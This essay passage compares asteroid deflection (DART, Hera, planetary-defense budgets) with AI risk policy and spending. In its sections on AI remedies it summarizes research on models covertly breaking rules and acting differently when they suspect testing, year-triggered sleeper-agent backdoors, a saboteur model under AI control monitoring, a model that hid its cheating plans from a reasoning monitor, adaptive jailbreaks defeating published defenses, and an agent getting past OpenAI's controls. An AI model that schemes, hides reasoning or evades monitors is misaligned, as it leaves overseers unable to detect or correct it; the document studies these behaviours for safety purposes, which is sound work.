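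The state AI laws only partly match aviation's incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether the model's developer had to report it would depend on how the second rule is interpreted. A law on the aviation model would require reports of such cases even though nobody was hurt, while there is still time to learn from them.

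## Testing a remedy: DART, Hera and what AI safety can test

Finding a dangerous asteroid helps most if somebody can deflect it. On 26 September 2022 NASA tested the simplest method, a kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's path by hitting it. AI researchers can test their remedies far more often than NASA can, but it is harder to know what to conclude from a successful test.

### How a collision moves an asteroid

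A spacecraft that hits an asteroid passes its momentum on to it. The blow also throws rock back into space, roughly towards where the spacecraft came from, and the recoil pushes the asteroid further, as exhaust pushes a rocket. Scientists describe the total push with a factor called beta:

change in speed = beta × (spacecraft mass × spacecraft speed) ÷ asteroid mass

A beta of 1 means the rock thrown off by the impact added no momentum to the asteroid, and a beta of 2 means it added as much as the spacecraft did.

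DART had a mass of about 580 kilograms and hit Dimorphos, which is about 151 meters wide, at 6.14 kilometers per second. If Dimorphos has a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic meter, its mass is about 4.3 billion kilograms, and the spacecraft's momentum alone would change Dimorphos's speed by 0.82 millimeters per second.

NASA chose Dimorphos because it is a moon, and nobody could have quickly measured such a small change in an asteroid's path around the Sun. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, at a distance of about 1.2 kilometers. Before the impact, it moved at about 18 centimeters per second and took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. For a circular orbit, *DART Mission Determination of Momentum Transfer* (2020) gives a formula linking the period to the energy, from which it follows that a small percentage change in speed changes the period by three times that percentage.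 Slowing Dimorphos by 0.82 millimeters per second would shorten its orbit by about 10 minutes, because a slowed moon drops closer to Didymos, where an orbit takes less time.

Before the impact, Stickle and colleagues (2022) used simulations in *Effects of impact and target parameters* to predict a beta between 1 and 5, depending on what Dimorphos was made of. By the same rough arithmetic, its orbital period would change by 10 to 50 minutes.

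Telescopes on the ground measured the change in orbital period by timing eclipses. The pair dims slightly when one asteroid passes into the other's shadow, and the interval between these dips gives the period. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports that radar gave a first estimate about 12 hours after the impact, a shortening of 36 minutes, plus or minus 15. Astronomers observed their first eclipse about 17 hours later. The final figure was a shortening of 33 minutes, plus or minus one.

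Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, converted this into a change of speed. They ran 100,000 combinations of the uncertain quantities through a model of the two asteroids and found that DART had slowed Dimorphos along its orbit by 2.70 ± 0.10 millimeters per second, 3.3 times as much as the spacecraft's push alone would have. Their beta, assuming a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic meter, is 3.61, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. It is higher than 3.3 because DART did not hit exactly head-on and the rock did not fly out exactly along the orbit.

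ESA's *Glimpses of Hera's target asteroids inspire new science* (2024) described the 33 minutes as "at the upper end of predictions". In a newer announcement, ESA calls it much greater than predicted. The older description fits the published range better.

### Weighing Dimorphos

The 2023 estimate of beta depended on the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured. A small moon's orbit depends almost entirely on the mass of the body it circles, so astronomers could learn the mass of Didymos by timing eclipses, but very little about the mass of its moon. A heavier Dimorphos would have needed a harder push to slow down by the same amount. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave a range for beta of 2.2 to 4.9, for densities between 1,500 and 3,300 kilograms per cubic meter.

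Two newer studies get around the problem in different ways. In *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026) measured how DART changed the pair's path around the Sun. Using radar and the moments when the asteroids passed in front of stars, they found that the pair's speed changed by 11.7 micrometers per second, or about 4 centimeters an hour. Astronomers know the mass of the pair, so this gives the momentum directly. From that, the team could work out how heavy Dimorphos must be to have slowed by 2.7 millimeters per second.

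Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, adjusted a computer model of the ejected rock until its images matched those taken by LICIACube, a small Italian spacecraft that flew past minutes after the impact, and by the Hubble telescope over the following weeks. In their best-studied solution, pieces moving faster than 1 meter per second made up only 4 percent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 percent of the recoil. Pieces less than 3 centimeters in radius accounted for nearly all the brightness, but larger ones supplied 41 percent of the recoil, so the plume's brightness was a poor guide to how well the impact had worked.

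| Estimate | Main evidence | Density of Dimorphos (kg per cubic meter) | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickle and colleagues, 2022 | Simulations before the impact | Unknown | 1–5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | Orbit around Didymos | 2,400, assumed | 3.61 (+0.19, −0.25) |
| Makadia and colleagues, 2026 | The pair's orbit around the Sun | 1,540 ± 220 | 2.0 ± 0.3 |
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | Images of the ejected rock | About 1,435 | 2.13 ± 0.19 |

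The last two rows agree well, although they measure slightly different things, since some of the rock that left Dimorphos never escaped Didymos. They suggest the moon is lighter than scientists had assumed and beta is nearer 2 than 4. Chesley, Makadia and colleagues (2025), in *First detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, had already concluded that Dimorphos is much less dense than Didymos. Dimorphos is probably a loose pile of rubble that Didymos once threw off, with a lot of empty space inside.

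ESA's Hera spacecraft can now check these predictions. One of its main tasks is to find the mass of Dimorphos from the pull of its gravity on Didymos and on nearby spacecraft. A mass of about 4.3 billion kilograms would support the 2023 beta figure of 3.6, and one of about 2.8 billion would support a beta a little above 2. The figure of 2.7 millimeters per second for the speed change will hold whatever mass Hera finds, but planners need beta to predict what the same spacecraft would do to another asteroid.

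### What Hera has seen so far

Scientists had debated whether DART left a crater, changed the whole shape of Dimorphos, or left it much as it was. The first results, which ESA presented on 25 November 2026, show some of each. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) quotes Hera's lead scientist, Patrick Michel, as saying that the impact flattened the side DART hit into a crater the size of a sports stadium, spanning the asteroid's entire width. The boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in DART's pictures.

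Dimorphos is also tumbling chaotically as it circles Didymos, and hundreds of boulders a few meters across surround the pair. Michael Kueppers, the mission scientist, told Reuters it was surprising to see such a large crater without a major change on the opposite side (*New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*, The Straits Times, 2026).

These are early results from a distance. The pictures Hera took on 3 November have a resolution of about 3 meters per pixel, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, so Dimorphos is only about 50 pixels wide in them. Hera was due to move in to about 13 kilometers in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027. One of them will use radar to look inside an asteroid for the first time.

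Gravity between two bodies so close together depends on their shapes, so a small part of the 33 minutes could come from the flattening and not from the push. Better maps should let scientists separate the two. According to *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025), boulders flying off sideways should also have tilted the orbit of Dimorphos by about 0.85 degrees, enough to carry it nearly 20 meters above and below its old plane. Telescopes on Earth cannot see a tilt that small, but Hera should be able to.

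### Why the push has to come early

A change of 2.7 millimeters per second sounds useless against something moving at 20 or 30 kilometers per second, but the effect accumulates. Suppose a spacecraft gives the same push to a lone asteroid, along its path around the Sun. As with Dimorphos, the period changes by three times the percentage change in speed, so the asteroid arrives a little earlier or later on every circuit. After several circuits, the distance it has gained or lost along its path is about

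shift = 3 × change in speed × time since the push

Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so the shift is 3 × 0.0027 × 316 million meters, or about 2,500 kilometers. That is less than half the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometers, so an asteroid heading for the middle of the Earth would still hit it.

| Time between push and predicted impact | Shift from a 2.7 mm/s push | Push needed to shift one Earth radius |
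|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,300 km | 13 mm/s |
| 10 years | 2,500 km | 6.7 mm/s |
| 25 years | 6,400 km | 2.7 mm/s |
| 50 years | 12,800 km | 1.3 mm/s |

The true requirement is somewhat higher, because the Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss. Building and flying the spacecraft takes additional time. NASA began funding DART in 2015 and hit Dimorphos seven years later, and Hera needed two years to reach the same asteroid. A government would want decades of warning about a threat like this, which only a survey can provide.

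Size matters even more. A 1-kilometer asteroid as dense as Dimorphos would have about 290 times the mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by less than a hundredth of a millimeter per second. Moving it one Earth radius in ten years would take about 720 impacts like DART's, compared with about 20 for an asteroid 300 meters wide and three for one the size of Dimorphos. Heavier or faster spacecraft would reduce these numbers. Even so, the National Research Council concluded in 2010 that nuclear explosions, which nobody has tested on an asteroid, were the only practical way to deal with objects larger than a kilometer, short of sending a hundred or more massive impactors.

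### What one test leaves open

DART hit only one asteroid, which is probably loosely held together. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) suggests that the high beta may reflect the particular properties of Dimorphos, because gravity and the strength of the material affect how much rock flies out. A solid block of rock or metal might respond differently. Cheng and colleagues wrote only that if beta turned out to be above 2 for many kinds of asteroid, the same impactor could deflect larger ones or work with less warning. They also note that different combinations of strength, porosity and friction can produce the same beta in a simulation, so the measured beta doesn't fully explain why Dimorphos responded as it did.

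DART was light compared with what a real deflection might need, yet it reshaped one side of its target. A heavier impactor might break a loose asteroid apart and leave several large pieces on much the same course. Planners could send several smaller impactors instead, but DART did not establish how hard an asteroid can be hit before it breaks apart.

NASA also had plenty of notice. Astronomers had known about Didymos since 1996 and had measured its moon's orbit carefully before the launch. Nobody has yet hit a newly discovered asteroid with a spacecraft built in a hurry.

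These gaps are serious, but engineers know what they are and could close most of them with more missions of the same kind. Beta also has an approximate lower limit of 1, because the asteroid receives the spacecraft's own momentum even if no rock flies backwards. As long as the asteroid holds together, a planner can assume a beta of 1 and design a mission that works in the worst case.

### The power to aim

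Some astronomers thought it would be safer not to develop asteroid deflection until it was needed. Carl Sagan, who had already said he feared asteroids could be used as weapons, and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro made this case in *Nature* in 1994. They argued that large natural impacts are extremely rare while wars and reckless leaders are common, so a deflection system built before any threat appeared might be more dangerous than the asteroids.

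Suppose an impact of global consequence happens once every 500,000 years on average. If a deflection system eliminated that risk but created a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that someone would misuse it on the same scale, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be five times higher. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the probability of misuse, which nobody can calculate from orbital data.

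The worry is older than Sagan's version, and *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* traces it to Dandridge Cole, an American aerospace writer, in the early 1960s. Besides the difficulty of aiming, the paper gives another reason why the second number is probably tiny. The weapon takes months or years to arrive, and by then the war may be over or the victim may have pushed the asteroid away again. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, estimated that someone willing to wait a month or two could routinely find small asteroids to use as bombs, but thought these would be of only academic interest to states that already had nuclear weapons.

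DART also shows how hard it would be to aim an asteroid at the Earth. Suppose an asteroid the size of Dimorphos will pass the Earth in ten years at the distance of the Moon. Bringing it here would take about 150 pushes like DART's, and the attacker would have to get the total right to within 2 percent. After four years of study, scientists still do not know beta for Dimorphos that precisely. A defender needs less precision, because a push twice as strong as expected only makes the asteroid miss by more. An attacker could correct the course with further pushes, or look for an asteroid due to pass closer, but each correction would take time and be visible to telescopes.

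The objection is stronger for the distant future. If people settle other parts of the solar system, moving asteroids for mining may become routine, and a settlement in conflict with the Earth would have less to lose from a large impact here. The analysis also covers hackers hijacking a deflection mission already under way. This seems the most realistic near-term danger, although a spacecraft built to deflect an asteroid may not be able to steer it into the Earth.

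Sagan and Ostro's problem is more immediate for AI. A method that makes an AI system reliably do what its operator wants will also work for an operator who wants something terrible. The replies made about asteroids do not apply, because software is fast and easy to copy and aim. A successful remedy for loss of control would therefore not prevent misuse, and could make it easier. This is not a reason to avoid making AI controllable, since a system that nobody controls may be worse.

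### Remedies for AI

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls the technology for removing the asteroid risk "substantially better and better-defined" than the technology for reducing AI risk. She expects that a national science agency's chance of safely deflecting an asteroid, given several years of notice, may eventually come close to certainty, though it probably hasn't yet. "Better-defined" may be the more important part of her comparison. Everyone agrees that an asteroid has to miss the Earth, and an engineer can turn that goal into a required change in velocity, in millimeters per second. There is no agreed equivalent for making an AI system safe, because people would have to specify how the system should behave in every situation that matters, including ones nobody has thought of.

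Researchers can still test remedies for particular faults. They take a model that is known to misbehave, or train one to do so, then apply a treatment and measure how often the fault comes back. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied covert actions, such as a model secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of principles against deception before acting. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in the other.

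The thirtyfold reduction is hard to interpret because the trained models were also more likely to reason that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use, though they could not determine how much.

Other treatments have failed. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behavior survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that triggered bad behavior and trained the model against them, it sometimes learned to recognize its real trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

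AI control is a remedy that assumes a model may be working against its operators and tries to limit the harm. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write code while playing a saboteur. An older, weaker model that they trusted checked the code and sent the most suspicious samples to human reviewers. This caught sabotage much better than simpler precautions did. Of these methods, it comes closest to an engineer's worst-case assumption of a beta of 1, because it does not rely on the model having good aims. The weaker model must still be able to follow what the stronger one is doing.

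### From today's models to stronger ones

Dimorphos was harmless but obeyed the same physics as a dangerous asteroid. If a future threat is twice as wide as Dimorphos, engineers know it will be about eight times as heavy. AI researchers have no such formula to predict how well a remedy that works on one model will work on a model ten times as capable.

There are also specific reasons to expect problems when a treatment tested on current models is applied to more capable ones. A weak model that tries to deceive its testers usually does it badly, so a treatment may look successful because the remaining deception is easy to catch. People can check most of what current models produce, but they may be unable to check a system that does better research than they do. Researchers also mostly test treatments on faults they already know about or have planted themselves, so their tests will not cover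 a fault that first emerges in a more capable model.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build a stand-in for the problem of supervising something smarter than the supervisor. They had a small model at the level of GPT-2 label the answers to language tasks, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. With some help from the training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its teacher but below its own best. This suggests that a strong model can learn the intended task rather than just copy its weak supervisor's mistakes. The researchers warned that the analogy is imperfect. For instance, future models may easily imitate human mistakes because they have been trained on so much human writing.

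The best argument for optimism is that AI capabilities might grow in steps small enough that each new model differs only a little from the last, and researchers could retest every remedy at each step. They would have a great advantage over NASA, which has hit one asteroid, because they can run thousands of trials in a day and look inside the model afterwards. Retesting would work if dangerous behavior first appears in mild forms that someone notices. It would fail if a model becomes able to hide its behavior at about the same time as it becomes able to do serious damage.

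The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. As the optimists would hope, tests revealed AI models' tendency to attack targets outside their assignment before it had caused a catastrophe. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, with OpenAI's protections switched off, the newer of two OpenAI models did this several times more often. When a fault grows that fast between versions, developers have little time to work out a remedy on one model before the next arrives.

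### Hazards that respond

An asteroid does not adapt to the defense. If the impactor is heavy enough and arrives early enough, the calculation made before launch will still apply afterwards, unless an opponent with their own spacecraft interferes.

People who want to misuse an AI model do adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defenses against prompts that trick models into breaking their rules. Most of the original studies had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the new team tailored attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The earlier tests had mainly shown that the defenses stopped attacks that predated them.

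Training can produce something similar without anyone intending it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning. A second model could catch much of the cheating by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalized the first model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but stopped writing them down. A company that trains a model against its own monitor may therefore make the monitor useless, even as the monitor reports less cheating.

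OpenAI had a similar lesson outside the laboratory in September, when an agent got past controls the company had tightened after the Hugging Face attack. The new controls may well have stopped other attempts, but counting them would not have alerted the company to the one that worked.

Testers can allow for adaptation by giving skilled attackers full knowledge of a defense and plenty of time, and recording how long they need to defeat it. The UK institute's finding that newer safeguards took much longer to defeat is a result of this kind. A company can use such results to estimate roughly how much effort an attacker would need, and compare that with the effort an attacker is likely to make. The estimate may no longer hold once attackers find a new technique, and it is not a guarantee of safety, as an orbit that misses the Earth would be.

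## Paying and cooperating: what the asteroid budget suggests for AI

NASA spent $296.7 million on planetary defense in 2024, about 87 cents per American. Whether that is too little depends on how much a government should pay to save a life. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death, which is usually around $10 million. The economist Charles Jones used this figure to calculate what the United States should spend on AI risk, and Chevalier replied by looking at what the country had spent on asteroid defense.

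### Jones's calculation

Agencies infer the value of a statistical life from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Workers ask for more money to do dangerous jobs, and drivers pay extra for airbags. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that a person whose life is valued at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year. He also uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. It had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, largely by limiting their own activity.

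His model then allows for the limits of what money can do. In the main version, the disaster would happen ten years from now, unlimited spending could remove half of the 1 percent risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. An average American of 40 has about 40 years left to live, but only 30 by the time the disaster is due, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After a discount for the delay, that is about 120 times what an American consumes in a year. The best yearly spending is then roughly

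share of GDP ≈ removable risk × value of a life − 1 ÷ (share removed by a year's GDP × years of spending)

= 0.005 × 120 − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 40 percent

This shortcut works only for small shares. The exact solution is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, and it changes substantially when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main version | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
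|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people, as many as are now alive, also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

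The results in which the best spending is zero matter more than the average, which depends on the ranges Jones chose. With his other assumptions unchanged, the best spending falls to zero once the risk is below roughly 0.3 percent. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting collaboration put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, so on their estimate the best spending in Jones's model is zero. His calculation shows that people who put the risk at 1 percent should want to spend very large sums, but it gives the skeptics no reason to change their minds.

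### Chevalier's reply

Chevalier accepts that society should spend much more on AI risk. She doubts that the value of a statistical life predicts what governments will do about extinction. People who pay for airbags get the protection themselves, and during Covid a government could give vaccines to its own citizens first. Protection from extinction goes to everyone, whoever pays for it. Asteroid defense has the same feature, so she works out the price per life that American spending on it implies:

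- The yearly chance of an asteroid fatal to the United States, or a large part of it, is about 2.4 in a million without any defenses.
- Her rough guess is that recent work has halved it, which removes 1.2 in a million a year, or 12 in a million over ten years.
- For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 expected lives.
- The cost, estimated generously, is $3 billion, so each life cost about $0.75 million.

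That is a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. She concludes that the United States spends far less on this existential risk than the usual value of a life would justify. If governments also valued lives at a tenth of the benchmark when they dealt with AI, optimal spending in the main version of Jones's model would fall from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero.

### Testing the arithmetic

Chevalier calculates the yearly risk by adding the 1 in 700,000 chance of an impact that might end civilization to the chance of an impact in the United States that could destroy a city. For the second number, she multiplies the 1 in 20,000 chance of such an impact anywhere on Earth by 2 percent, the share of the Earth's surface that the United States covers. She then multiplies the total by the whole population, as if a city-destroying impact would kill everyone in the country. If such an impact killed a million people,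 halving the risk of one would save only about five lives in ten years. Leaving out the city-destroying impacts raises the cost per life saved to about $1.2 million.

A much larger correction also raises the cost per life, because astronomers had found most of the dangerous objects before NASA spent the money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), a charitable funder's review, they had tracked about 93 percent of the asteroids larger than 1 kilometer by September 2011, and none of these was a threat for the next few centuries. The spending Chevalier counts starts in 2015, so at most it could reduce the risk from the remaining 7 percent. If it halved that risk, each life saved cost about $18 million.

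Her ten-year horizon, by contrast, overstates the cost per life, because knowing an asteroid's orbit stays useful long after astronomers calculate it. Counting a century of benefits divides the cost per life by ten, or by about three if lives saved later count for 3 percent less each year. She also rounds the cost up. Her own estimates are under $2 billion for 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million for 2025, and using them would lower the cost per life by about a quarter.

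Finally, an asteroid slightly over 1 kilometer wide would not kill every American. Coefficient Giving cites asteroid scientist Alan Harris's unpublished 2012 estimate of 64 expected deaths a year worldwide. The last row of the table shows the result if the money halves this number and Americans, about 4 percent of humanity, get 4 percent of the benefit.

| Calculation, at a cost of $3 billion | American lives saved | Cost per life |
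|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's own | 4,100 | $0.75 million |
| Without city-destroying impacts | 2,400 | $1.2 million |
| Also counting only the 7% of large asteroids still missing | 170 | $18 million |
| The same over 100 years | 1,700 | $1.8 million |
| Harris's estimate over 100 years | 140 | $22 million |

In the last row, the United States paid about three times Jones's benchmark for each American life saved. Across all countries, the money saved about 3,200 lives at less than $1 million each, so it was still a bargain for the world.

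Chevalier's figure is closer for the whole history of the program than for the years she chose. Between the mid-1990s and now, astronomers went from knowing about 7 percent of the large asteroids to about 95 percent. Using her ten-year horizon and leaving out city-destroying impacts, that comes to about $0.7 million per life. But the early work was much cheaper than the later work. NASA spent less than $50 million to reach the Spaceguard goal by 2010, or about $12,000 per American life. Nearly all of the $3 billion was spent later, on the last few percent of large asteroids, on smaller asteroids, and on learning to deflect asteroids.

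A low price per life also doesn't show that the buyer would have refused a higher one. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 has not valued their life at $20. Chevalier deals with this by assuming constant returns, meaning that each extra dollar would have bought as much safety as the last. If that were true, governments could have saved more lives at the same low price but chose not to. Returns were not constant for large asteroids, because there were few left to find.

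Her conclusion is better supported by a search that Congress declined to fund. In 2003 NASA's team proposed searching for the 140-meter objects for at most $397 million. The cost is about $3 million per American life saved over 20 years, even after halving the number of deaths prevented to allow for people who would escape a tsunami. Congress required the search by law in 2005 but gave it almost no money for five years.

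### The ordinary case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI even if future generations count for nothing. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 10 percent for AI. Together these give about a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85 percent per decade.

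They then put together a ten-year package of measures, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion, and they assume it would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's chance of dying would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points.

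0.00055 × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit by 7 percent a year because it arrives at the end of the decade. They chose cautious numbers throughout. The $7 million is the lowest value of a life the Department of Transportation uses, and 7 percent is the highest discount rate federal agencies use. With the numbers they find more reasonable, the package is worth over $8 trillion, about 20 times its cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

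No more than $10 billion of the package goes to AI. By the cautious estimates, that money is well spent if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, which is close to the chance of a civilization-threatening asteroid impact in the same ten years.

The weak step is the assumption that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. In the main version of Jones's model, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0045 points. By Shulman and Thornley's method, that reduction is worth about $29 billion, so the package would cost far more than it is worth. The comparison is rough because Jones's model covers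 only AI, but the two assumptions differ by a factor of more than 20.

The disagreement is mainly about how much risk the first dollars remove. In Jones's model, the first 1 percent of a year's GDP removes less than 1 percent of the removable risk, whereas the first $50 million spent on the asteroid search removed most of the danger. No one has measured whether testing models or making companies report accidents does for AI even a small part of what the refitted telescopes did for asteroids. If it does, Jones's zeros are too pessimistic and the first few billion dollars are easy to justify.

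### What the United States and Europe have paid

The figures for 2008 to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), and the later ones from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

| Budget year | Planetary defense ($ million) | Spent on the largest spacecraft project |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | About 1 | None |
| 1998 | 3 | None |
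| 2008 | 3.3 | None |
| 2010 | 5.8 | None |
| 2012 | 20.4 | None |
| 2014 | 40.5 | None |
| 2016 | 50 | DART, 6.4 |
| 2018 | 76 | DART, 41 |
| 2019 | 157 | DART, 98 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | NEO Surveyor, 255.7 |
| 2026 (request) | 304.2 | NEO Surveyor, 266.3 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 81.0 | NEO Surveyor, 37.1 |

Almost all the growth in the asteroid budget since 2014 has gone to two spacecraft. Excluding the NEO Surveyor telescope, the 2024 budget was $41 million, almost the same as ten years earlier and smaller after inflation. NASA expects the total budget to fall by three-quarters once the telescope is in space.

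Dreier, who follows space policy for the Planetary Society, thinks the asteroid budget grew when the work was useful for something else. In the years after the 2005 law, NASA spent less on the search than on travel by its headquarters staff. His main example is the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. He notes that the White House had finalized its 2014 request before the Chelyabinsk explosion, so the explosion did not prompt it. Congress began paying for DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier attributes this to the Maryland laboratory that managed the mission, which was finishing a spacecraft and had no other planetary mission to follow it. If AI safety follows the same pattern, its budget will probably grow where it helps an agency do something it already wants to do, such as protect government computers from hackers.

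NEO Surveyor has been safe from recent cuts. The White House wanted to cut NASA's science budget for 2026 by 47 percent but still asked for $266.3 million for the telescope. Congress rejected nearly all the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) counted 53 science missions that the request would probably end, and NEO Surveyor was not among them. The House bill for 2027 would give it $283.7 million (American Geophysical Union, 2026). This may show that politicians value asteroid defense, but the White House also spared two other expensive missions that were close to launch.

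Europe spends much less than the United States. Its Hera mission cost about $398 million. Chevalier's generous estimate puts European spending at $193 million a year, half as much per person as the United States spends. Spreading Hera's cost over eight years gives about $50 million a year, roughly a seventh of what Europe and the United States spend together. Japan and others contribute instruments and missions, but Chevalier finds that no other country spends a meaningful amount. Even using her higher figure for Europe, the world spends about 6 cents per person per year.

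### Popular causes and small budgets

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12 percent for sending people to the Moon, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). Only 9 percent said that NASA should not monitor asteroids at all. Yet planetary defense received about 1.2 percent of NASA's 2024 budget, while the programs for returning to the Moon received many times as much.

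The poll is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Chevalier says 60 percent of people wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's highest priority, but Pew asked about each activity separately, so people could call several of them top priorities and didn't have to say which program should lose money. Chevalier suggests that approval does not turn into pressure for a larger budget because the public finds it hard to judge whether spending on a very unlikely disaster is enough.

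She expects this to be worse for AI, where even experts disagree on the odds. Many Americans are worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50 percent said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 10 percent said they were more excited than concerned. YouGov found in mid-2025 that 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The 2026 exit polls showed similar concern.

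Some AI polls do mention a trade-off. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. That majority is larger than the one for asteroid defense, even though the question mentioned slower development. But "rules for AI safety and data security" covers privacy as well as extinction, so the result does not show how many people would accept slower progress to prevent a catastrophe.

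### What anybody spends on AI safety

AI safety has no equivalent of NASA's budget line for asteroid defense. Britain started its AI testing institute with £100 million, and Congress allowed the American counterpart up to $10 million for 2024. The US National Science Foundation has funded $20 million in grants, and the charity Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical research in early 2025. These four sums total about $195 million over several years, less than NASA spent on asteroids in 2024 alone. The full total is higher because other governments and charities also fund this work.

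The companies probably spend more than all of these, but they do not publish comparable figures, and it is hard to say what should count as safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, protects the public but also makes a product that businesses will buy. Companies' promises are a poor guide to what they will spend. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year, after both leaders had left, one of whom said the team had struggled to get computing power.

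A limit on the total is easier to find. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put the minimum at 1 percent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year. All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, at the rate they earned it in the third quarter of 2026, would cover about a third of that.

AI safety research probably could not absorb $310 billion. In a 2025 web forum post, Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working on AI safety full time, so Jones's minimum would provide about $280 million a year for each of them. But most of what Americans "spent" on Covid was output they gave up, not money they paid out. Likewise, a government that spent 1 percent of GDP on AI risk would probably do it mainly by slowing down a profitable technology, with research making up a small part of the total. Jones also suggests taxing the chips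 used to train AI, which would slow the technology a little and raise some money for safety research.

### Free riders and rivals

People who gave nothing towards the Sentinel telescope would have been as safe as its donors. Economists call this free-riding. Countries can do it too, because an orbit calculated in Arizona protects Brazil and Indonesia as much as the United States. Each country compares the cost with the benefit to its own citizens, so together they buy less protection than they would all want.

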